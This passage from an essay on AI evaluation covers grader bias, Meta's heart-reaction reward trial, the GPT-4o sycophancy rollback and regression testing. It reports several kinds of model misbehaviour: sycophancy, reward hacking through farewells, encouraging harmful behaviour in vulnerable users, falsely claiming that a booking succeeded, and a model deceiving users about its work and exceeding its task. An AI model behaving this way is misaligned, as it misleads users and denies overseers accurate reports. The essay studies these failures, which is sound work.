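- **Repeated runs:** Most graders now judge an answer up to three, four or five times, and raise an alarm only if every run finds a failure.
- **New grader models:** The company chose the model separately for each fault.
- **Softer rubrics:** Many of the written criteria now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the answer. Under the old rubric for flattery, three phrases of praise close together were enough for a failure, even when the answer also corrected the student's work.

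The company measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases. Before the changes, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). Afterwards, they raised 88, of which 43 were correct (48.9%).

The drop in flags is large enough to be convincing, but the two percentages are not fully comparable because people checked all 88 later flags, while fixed rules settled many of the earlier ones. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 even though the graders had become much more lenient. MagicSchool had tightened some rubrics, which may explain part of the rise, but the first check may also have dismissed real faults. The company also tuned the graders on the same cases it used to measure them, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

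MagicSchool tested whether the graders still caught serious faults by running them on 570 synthetic failures, and they caught every one. Staff had chosen unmistakable cases, and the smallest set, for one grader, had only 12. A perfect score on 12 cases is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The test also did not measure how many moderate faults the softer rubrics now let through.

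Rohlfs and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each change separately, but repetition can remove only the errors that vary between runs. If the errors in the example were independent, all three runs would wrongly flag only one sound answer in a million. But a model that misreads a rubric once will often misread it again. If half the false alarms recur in every run, about 500 remain per 100,000 answers, and with 100 faulty answers among them, only one flag in six is right. Removing the recurring false alarms requires a better rubric or a different model.

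### Bias, and the human ratings that remain necessary

Model graders are fast and cheap. If the grader stays the same, a developer can also use it to judge last year's answers and today's under the same conditions, which is rarely possible with changing teams of human raters. MagicSchool found that this consistency is lost when a vendor alters the model.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that where correct answers exist, rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is also evidence against the worry that such comparisons mainly reward style. The result is more reassuring for mathematics or factual questions than for tone or helpfulness, which have no answer key. Ranking a range of models is also easier than telling apart two versions of the same model.

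Model graders are known to prefer longer answers. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) added instructions to the grader's prompt to counter this, and Artificial Analysis adjusts scores on a health benchmark for length. Models may also favour their own work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier findings of such favouritism. Artificial Analysis uses graders from three companies to reduce this risk, although this doesn't help against a bias that all the graders share. It found little favouritism when it checked the panel for its legal benchmark.

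Collecting more gradings doesn't correct a grader's bias either. Suppose experts would prefer a new version 52% of the time, but its answers are shorter, and the grader's bias toward longer answers lowers its win rate by four percentage points. With 10,000 gradings, the measured win rate will be close to 48%, with a standard error of half a point. The developer would wrongly take this as strong evidence that experts prefer the old version.

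Expert judgments on a random sample of the same comparisons can correct this:

Corrected win rate = experts' win rate on the sample + w × (model grader's win rate on everything − model grader's win rate on the sample)

The weight w is larger the more closely the two sets of verdicts correlate. The correction removes the grader's bias, but it saves surprisingly few expert judgments. If there are no ties and wins and losses are about equally common, a grader that agrees with experts a share a of the time has a correlation of 2a − 1 with their verdicts. Even with unlimited model gradings and the best weight, the share of expert judgments still needed is:

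1 − (2a − 1)²

OpenAI's automated grader agrees with experts 65.7% of the time. With a grader at that level, the developer would still need about 950 of the 1,050 expert judgments, or 90%, and would save roughly $9,000 of the $90,300. If the grader agreed with experts as often as they agree with one another, the developer would still need 83% of the judgments, because much of the remaining variation comes from the experts. At 90% agreement, 36% of the judgments would be enough.

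To save more, a developer has to measure the grader's bias once and assume it stays the same for later releases. That assumption is risky if a new version writes in a different style, and riskier if the developer has trained it on the same grader's scores, which can lead to reward hacking.

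## Users as raters: Meta's trial of heart reactions as a reward

Experts and crowdworkers charge for every judgment, but users sometimes rate a chatbot's answers for free. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to use these ratings. Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users had left on the Meta AI chatbot's answers, used that model to train two new versions of the chatbot, and tested both on live users.

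### Why Meta chose hearts

Users leave a heart by pressing and holding on an answer and picking the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and linked to whether people kept using the chatbot. They compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

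People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so the link doesn't show that hearts make people stay. The link also looks stronger than it is because it is stated per ten percentage points of heart rate. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so ten points is a hundred times the average. In the live test, the most successful version raised the rate to 0.128%. Even if hearts did make people stay, the regression would predict that this increase raises their odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

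Praise is also scarce in other chat logs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, *WildReward* (2026) found no explicit feedback in about 82% and complaints or corrections in 17%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation instead. Meta's users often used a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, which mattered once Meta trained the chatbot on hearts.

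### Training on a signal that is usually absent

A random sample of a million answers would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. Their reward model takes as input up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer will get a heart. Because hearts are much more common in the training set than in real use, its scores overstate the real probability and are useful only for comparing answers.

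When the researchers tested the reward model on answers from later conversations, it scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, because hearts cluster in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the two answers in each comparison usually come from different chats.

The researchers tested whether such data can teach a model to choose between answers to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But Anthropic's raters had judged every answer, while most of Meta's users never react, so an answer without a heart may still have been good.

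The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They kept even adversarial examples instead of filtering heavily, and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias. The usual filters for careless raters would not have solved this either, since a user who dislikes a refusal is giving an honest opinion.

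The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each of these two goals had its own prompts and a reward model trained on paid raters' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, and the algorithm trained it on the one with the highest reward.

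### Predicting hearts before a release

The reward model can also serve as an offline evaluation. Han and colleagues had ten earlier candidate models answer the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between each model's average predicted score and the change in hearts during its A/B test. They conclude that checking the score is enough for Meta to block any release that would reduce hearts, which would make it a very cheap regression test.

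Ten models are too few to support such a strong claim. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and a few outliers can produce a high correlation. Meta removed the numbers from the published chart, so readers can't tell how far apart the models were. Even with a true correlation of 0.95, the typical prediction error is 31% of the standard deviation of the live changes. If that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, predictions would typically be off by about 3 points, and a model with a predicted gain of 2% could easily receive fewer hearts.

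None of the ten models had been trained on the heart score, so their differences in score were a by-product of other changes. Training directly on the score can lead to reward hacking, and a correlation among these ten models can't show whether the score would remain accurate under that training.

The moderate and aggressive versions are a small test of this. Their average scores were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, and their live rates of heart reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The score still predicted the direction and rough size of the change, but two versions can't show what would happen with more training.

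### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score, offline | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Rise in live heart rate | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
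| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta calculated a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for the 9.7% rise. The interval for the 28% rise is about 19% to 37%. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between rewards are meaningful, and here those are 0.07 and 0.25 points. If the scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the baseline's answers to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance, which seems fair for a loss of that size,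 but the helpfulness figures are a reward model's estimates. Confirming a 52% win rate with people would take thousands of judgments.

The safety reward did not fully correct the bias against refusals either, since violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. But if the safety test had only 1,000 prompts, a rise that small could easily be due to chance.

### How many prompts a rare reaction needs

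Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates. Here p is the average of the two rates, δ the difference between them and n the number of prompts per version:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

For a rare reaction, 5% significance and 90% power, this is roughly 21/(p × r²), where r is the relative rise. At a heart rate of 0.1%, it gives the following:

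| True rise in heart rate | Prompts per version for 90% power | Power with 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 305,000 | Over 99% |
| 9.7% | 2.3 million | 56% |
| 5% | 8.6 million | 20% |
| 2% | 53 million | 7% |

Meta's test was large enough to detect the aggressive version's gain reliably, but not the moderate version's. If the moderate version's true gain is 9.7%, a second test of the same size would find a significant difference only 56% of the time. When a test has so little power, significant results tend to be inflated by chance, so the true gain may well be smaller than 9.7%.

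Ordinary updates probably change the rate of heart reactions by much less than 28%. If an assistant answers ten million prompts a day and each version in the test receives 10% of them, detecting the 28% rise would take less than eight hours, but detecting a 2% change would take 53 days. The company may have replaced both versions by then.

### Meta randomised users but counted prompts

These figures assume that every prompt is an independent observation, as Meta's significance test did. But Meta randomised users, who each send many prompts and differ in how readily they give hearts. A few users who give many hearts can considerably raise the rate of the group they are assigned to. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) distinguishes the randomisation unit, here the user, from the analysis unit, here the prompt. When one user supplies many prompts, the ordinary formula can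 understate the error.

Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation in which users had about five sessions each. Ignoring the dependence between sessions from the same user produced false positives 11.4% of the time instead of 5%. One of their real experiments needed four weeks of data, although the ordinary formula had given one week.

Meta's 9.7% result would lose statistical significance if the variance were just 17% higher than Meta's formula gives. If every user sends 20 prompts, and only one user in twenty ever gives hearts, doing so on 2% of the answers they receive, the variance is 36% higher and the p-value rises from 0.034 to about 0.07. The 28% result would still be highly significant.

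The remedy is to measure variation between users, with an approximation called the delta method:

Variance of the heart rate ≈ variance across users of (hearts − heart rate × prompts) / (number of users × average prompts per user²)

The calculation needs no new data, only a record of which user sent each prompt.

The number of hearts per prompt can also rise just because conversations get shorter. If a user leaves one heart at the end of every conversation, and the chatbot ends conversations after eight answers instead of ten, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5% with no additional hearts. Comparing hearts per user would be safer, because the versions trained on hearts did tend to end conversations.

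### What the chatbot learned to exploit

In Meta's training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive a heart. After training on hearts, the chatbot said goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and did so again each time the user continued. In another conversation, a version trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

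The moderate version seems to show a milder form of this reward hacking, although Han and colleagues saw it only in the aggressive version. The share of answers with "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version too, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If the extra answers with "bye" also earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 2 of the aggressive version's 28 percentage points. The chatbot's tone probably mattered more. Its answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may prefer this tone, in which case the hearts reflect a real improvement for them. The hearts are weak evidence of accuracy, though, since Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling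 factual answers from false ones.

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, they made 2% of the users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial change.

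Such users were easy to spot in the simulation because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible. Another experiment depended less on unusual users. The model could not complete a booking because its software tool had failed, but the simulated users couldn't see the error and, like real users in that position, couldn't account for it in their ratings. They gave better feedback when the model reported success, so it learned to lie.

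### BlenderBot 3x and newer products

Meta had trained a chatbot on user feedback before its trial with hearts. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, which learned from conversations on a public website. On that site, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users liked about 2% of the bot's messages, roughly twenty times the rate of hearts on Meta AI.

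The researchers had three crowdworkers check a sample of these messages. They judged 89.7% of liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of messages without feedback, so a like added only a little information. The crowdworkers also approved of 53.2% of the messages users marked as nonsensical.

A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users was 80.7% accurate. Filtering out users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised this only to 82.0%, and such a filter can also remove people with unusual tastes. A reward model trained on fewer than 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, but crowdworkers had also labelled the test answers, which gave this model an advantage.

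In the final evaluation, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. Users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. These user figures come from only 957 conversations. If each version had half of them and they were of the usual length, each sent about 5,800 messages. With that many messages, the rise in likes is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if messages are independent, but the fall in dislikes could be.

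A newer Meta project again relied mainly on paid raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that reward models trained on user reactions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers above questions. Many reactions also came at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team links this weakness to OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT. They used predicted user reactions only to help choose which sampled answers to train the model on.

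Paid raters did not prevent reward hacking. The twelfth version's reward-model win rate over its predecessor rose to an unusually high 70.7% on user traffic, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning. Its live tests usually give each version 10% of traffic for a week and average engagement over users, which avoids treating one person's messages as independent. Engagement is also far more common than heart reactions, although a person may keep chatting without being well served.

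Actions that users take as they work can provide even more data. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that its suggestion model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept each suggestion. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions but had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If users accept 30% of suggestions, detecting a 2% relative rise takes about 123,000 suggestions per version, compared with 53 million prompts for hearts.

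Models can still exploit frequent signals. Cursor also trains a coding agent on user responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the agent learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions, but neither reward measured whether a question was useful.

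### What users notice that graders miss

Written complaints are much more common than hearts, and users can explain in them what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model revise faulty answers with and without such feedback. In real conversations, a strong model fixed the reported problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. However, another language model judged these fixes, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check.

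Although a model wrote the feedback, their experiment with deliberately damaged answers is more reliable because the researchers knew what the error was. They selected cases where the strong model had fixed the error with the feedback but not without it, then asked a model grader to compare the two revisions. The grader preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would miss much of the improvement.

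Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. A complaint can reflect only one person's wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions wanting a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to screen for such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

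## When ratings and testers disagreed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on users' reactions, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update within days of releasing it. The update had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was wrong.

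### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, it typically tests many small training changes separately, combines them in one model and evaluates that model for release. With the April changes, OpenAI aimed to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

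Other rewards covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, and three changes each add 0.4 points for it. Any one change still leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, so training discourages flattery, but all three together produce a net reward of 0.2 points, so training encourages it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal. Testing the combined model could, but only if the test measured flattery.

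OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit and argues that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest of several rewards. "Always" is probably too strong, since Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often in a trial when hearts had a larger weight, which suggests that a reward's weight matters too. OpenAI did not disclose the weight it gave to thumbs.

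In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account of the same title, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first statement describes them as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

### What each check showed

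OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across in long hands-on use | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
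| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this research part of its release process. It had not explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had some tests of deception and hallucination but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block releases.

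The good result in the A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and then used thumbs ratings as one measure of whether users liked it. If users reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering and the test counts that as an improvement. The side-by-side choices were a separate measure, but the same users made them and could favour agreeable answers there too.

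OpenAI did not publish how many people were in the A/B test, how large their preference was, or how many testers had doubts. It said it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

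### Why more ratings would not have helped

As with a biased model grader, more ratings would have reduced only the random error and not the bias that users shared. The two combine as follows, where b is the bias, p the measured win rate and n the number of independent votes:

Expected squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose users would prefer the new version 47% of the time after reflecting, but flattery raises its win rate to 53% when they vote on the spot, a bias of six percentage points. In the table, the typical total error is the square root of the expected squared error, and the last column uses the usual 5% significance test.

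| Votes | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) | Chance of a significant win for the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Over 99% |

After about 70 votes, the bias is larger than the standard error. The test would usually be inconclusive with 100 votes, which might make the developer cautious, but with 10,000 votes it would almost certainly favour the worse version. Normalisation would not correct the bias, because the raters share it.

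Changing who rates the answers might help. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outside rater has less reason than a business plan's author to enjoy praise of the plan. Schulman calls the choice between users and outside raters important and understudied.

A test aimed at sycophancy would have needed far fewer judgments than a large A/B test. The developer could have written questions in which the user confidently states something false, then counted how often the model agreed. If, hypothetically, the old version agreed 10% of the time and the new one 25%, the test would need about 135 questions per version for 90% power. Users noticed the actual change within days, so it was probably large enough for a modest test to detect.

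The full release probably gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence, which more thumbs ratings would not have supplied. Lambert describes a huge public backlash, and people who complain publicly can explain what is wrong and show examples. OpenAI says it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, but not which of them revealed the problem. The speed with which it noticed the problem might count against this argument if the release had helped only by reaching more users.

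The ratings may also have been right about most conversations. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a far better assistant for most requests and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the average rating was accurate but hid serious harm in a minority of conversations. More ratings could then have helped, provided that OpenAI analysed those conversations separately and the users in them did not simply enjoy the agreement. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not focused on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

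### The case for following the numbers

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, estimating that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release and that nearly all of them looked good. New models often behave oddly, and it can be very hard for a tester to say what is wrong or even to be sure that anything is. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely and hallucinated, but those faults were minor compared with GPT-4o's.

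Such impressions come from a few people, and a second group might not share them. OpenAI's testers know the Model Spec well, but the company says their work also involves "judgment and taste". If a developer held back every update that made someone uneasy, it would lose many good ones. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about nine in ten of the flawed updates and a third of the sound ones. Then only about one in eight of the updates that made them uneasy would have a serious flaw.

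The April episode is weak evidence of how often testers are right when they disagree with the ratings, because it became famous precisely because they were right. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that later proved harmless. Lambert cites a maxim of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when anecdotes and data disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data usually measure the wrong thing. The maxim describes this case well, but that does not establish how often it is true.

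Even so, a one-in-eight chance of a serious flaw justifies a few more days of testing before a release to 500 million people. OpenAI presented its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it solely because of the testers' doubts. It could also have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, worked out what those had in common and tested for it. The small number of doubts would then have mattered much less, because they would have served as a hypothesis to test.

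Lambert reports that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. OpenAI's account fits Lambert's explanation, since the company had a written rule against sycophancy but didn't test for it before release.

### What OpenAI changed, and GPT-6.1 Astra

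OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

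OpenAI had also said in its first statement that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. This could reduce the bias if people tire of flattery or later regret the advice they received. It would help less if users stay pleased with a model that always agrees with them, and long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up.

By 2026 OpenAI was testing behaviour more widely before a release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes tests of whether the model deceives users, such as one in coding and one with a broken search tool. It also measures hallucination in cases that users had flagged. Using user reports to choose test cases avoids part of the problem with using them as a reward, because the model is not rewarded for pleasing the person who reported the fault. Separately, OpenAI had slowed the model's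 release in August because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on faults such as laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessor. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond its original task without checking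 with the user.

User ratings would be a poor way to find this fault, because a user who believes a false report of success has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a model learned to claim falsely that it had made a booking. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that someone who gives an agent a task needs to know whether its account of its own actions is reliable. To detect deception, a tester has to compare that account with a record of what the agent did.

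The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI now treats deception as a reason to stop a release, which it mostly did not do in April 2025. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promise to act on testers' impressions when the numbers look good, because this time its own tests had found the fault. A better test of that promise would be a model that scores well on every measure but still makes experienced testers uneasy. If OpenAI quietly delayed such a model, outsiders would probably not hear of it.

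OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour during internal use before the wider release. Internal use gives staff more time to notice problems that no test covers, but they may not use the model as the public does. In 2025 Lambert suggested that many people at leading AI companies overlook the problems of a single default personality because they use carefully written prompts or more advanced versions than the average user has.

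## Benchmark regression tests in industry: the Claude quality failures of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through internal tests before the public could try the model. Developers run such offline tests on far more changes than they could pay people to rate. Outsiders can seldom judge how well the tests work, because companies rarely describe the faults they miss. Anthropic has done so twice, in September 2025 and April 2026, each time after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had become worse.

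Of the six changes that Anthropic describes, three were faults in the systems that run the models, and three affected settings, memory and instructions in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. None involved reward training, but they still show how well a developer can detect a decline, because Anthropic eventually identified the causes and when they began.

### The case for fixed questions

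When a program scores a regression test, there are no human raters who might become stricter between runs, and the developer pays only for computing time. If a result looks odd, the developer can rerun the test the same day.

The comparison is also very sensitive because it is paired, with both versions answering the same questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested compressed versions of open models, which store numbers less precisely to save money. They compared each version with the original using McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose b answers changed from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. If compression did no harm, b should be about half of b + c, like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses.

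One compressed version of a small Llama 3.1 model scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original on 25,282 questions. About 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, an imbalance that chance would produce about once in 59,000 tests. If each version had answered different questions, the same drop would have been 1.8 standard errors, too small to be significant in a two-sided test.

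The researchers also made four changes that should have been harmless, such as repeating the run or using other hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of individual results flipped, but the average moved by at most 0.14 points, and the test flagged none of these changes. A compressed version of a larger Llama model fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the program running it, since the model did much better in another program. Regression tests can therefore find faults in the software that runs a model as well as in the model itself.

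The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues call significant, 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, is less convincing. They tested 13 altered versions and raised an alarm if any of three significance tests gave a p-value below 5%, which can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. Their main test would detect a true drop of that size only about two times in three.

### How a release gate works

A release gate is a rule that a new version must pass certain tests before release. The developer tests the current version, preferably several times to see how much its score varies between runs, and then tests the candidate on the same questions. If the difference in scores stays within a limit chosen in advance, the candidate usually goes to a small "canary" group of users before everyone else.

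The wording of the limit can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a candidate scores 0.5 points lower on 500 questions, and 10% of results have flipped. The standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.3. A gate that blocks only statistically significant declines would pass this candidate, but one that requires evidence that any loss is smaller than two points would block it. Under the first rule, a developer can report "no regressions" because the test had too few questions to detect them.

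Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average score to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between versions A and B. Each σ² is the random variance in one version's answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Randomness sharply raises the number of questions needed. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

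A model's temperature controls how freely it varies its choice of words, and developers can remove most of this randomness by setting it to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. Amazon's researchers used temperature zero, which suits a search for compression damage. But a test at zero could miss a fault in the code that chooses words at random, and one of Anthropic's faults in 2025 was in that code.

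Running many benchmarks raises the risk of a false alarm, as trying several rater filters does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling all the questions into one test, which works best when a decline affects every benchmark. To detect a decline confined to one benchmark, they take the largest drop and simulate how often chance alone would produce a drop at least that large on any of the benchmarks.

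They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because these lengthen the test without adding evidence. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature above zero, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out would have nearly halved the test while keeping 86% of the flips in one compressed version and 89% in another.

This shortcut suits compression, which mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. But a fault that puts stray characters into a program can spoil answers to questions the model always got right before, and the shortened test leaves those questions out. To find such faults, a developer also needs easy questions, as in the tests with a pass rate near 100% that Anthropic's guide recommends.

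A gate also misses regressions that its marking program doesn't measure. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared versions of code-writing models on correctness, code quality and running time. GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o-mini regressed on running time. A benchmark that only counts correct results would miss the slower programs.

### Three faults at once in August 2025

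Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults:

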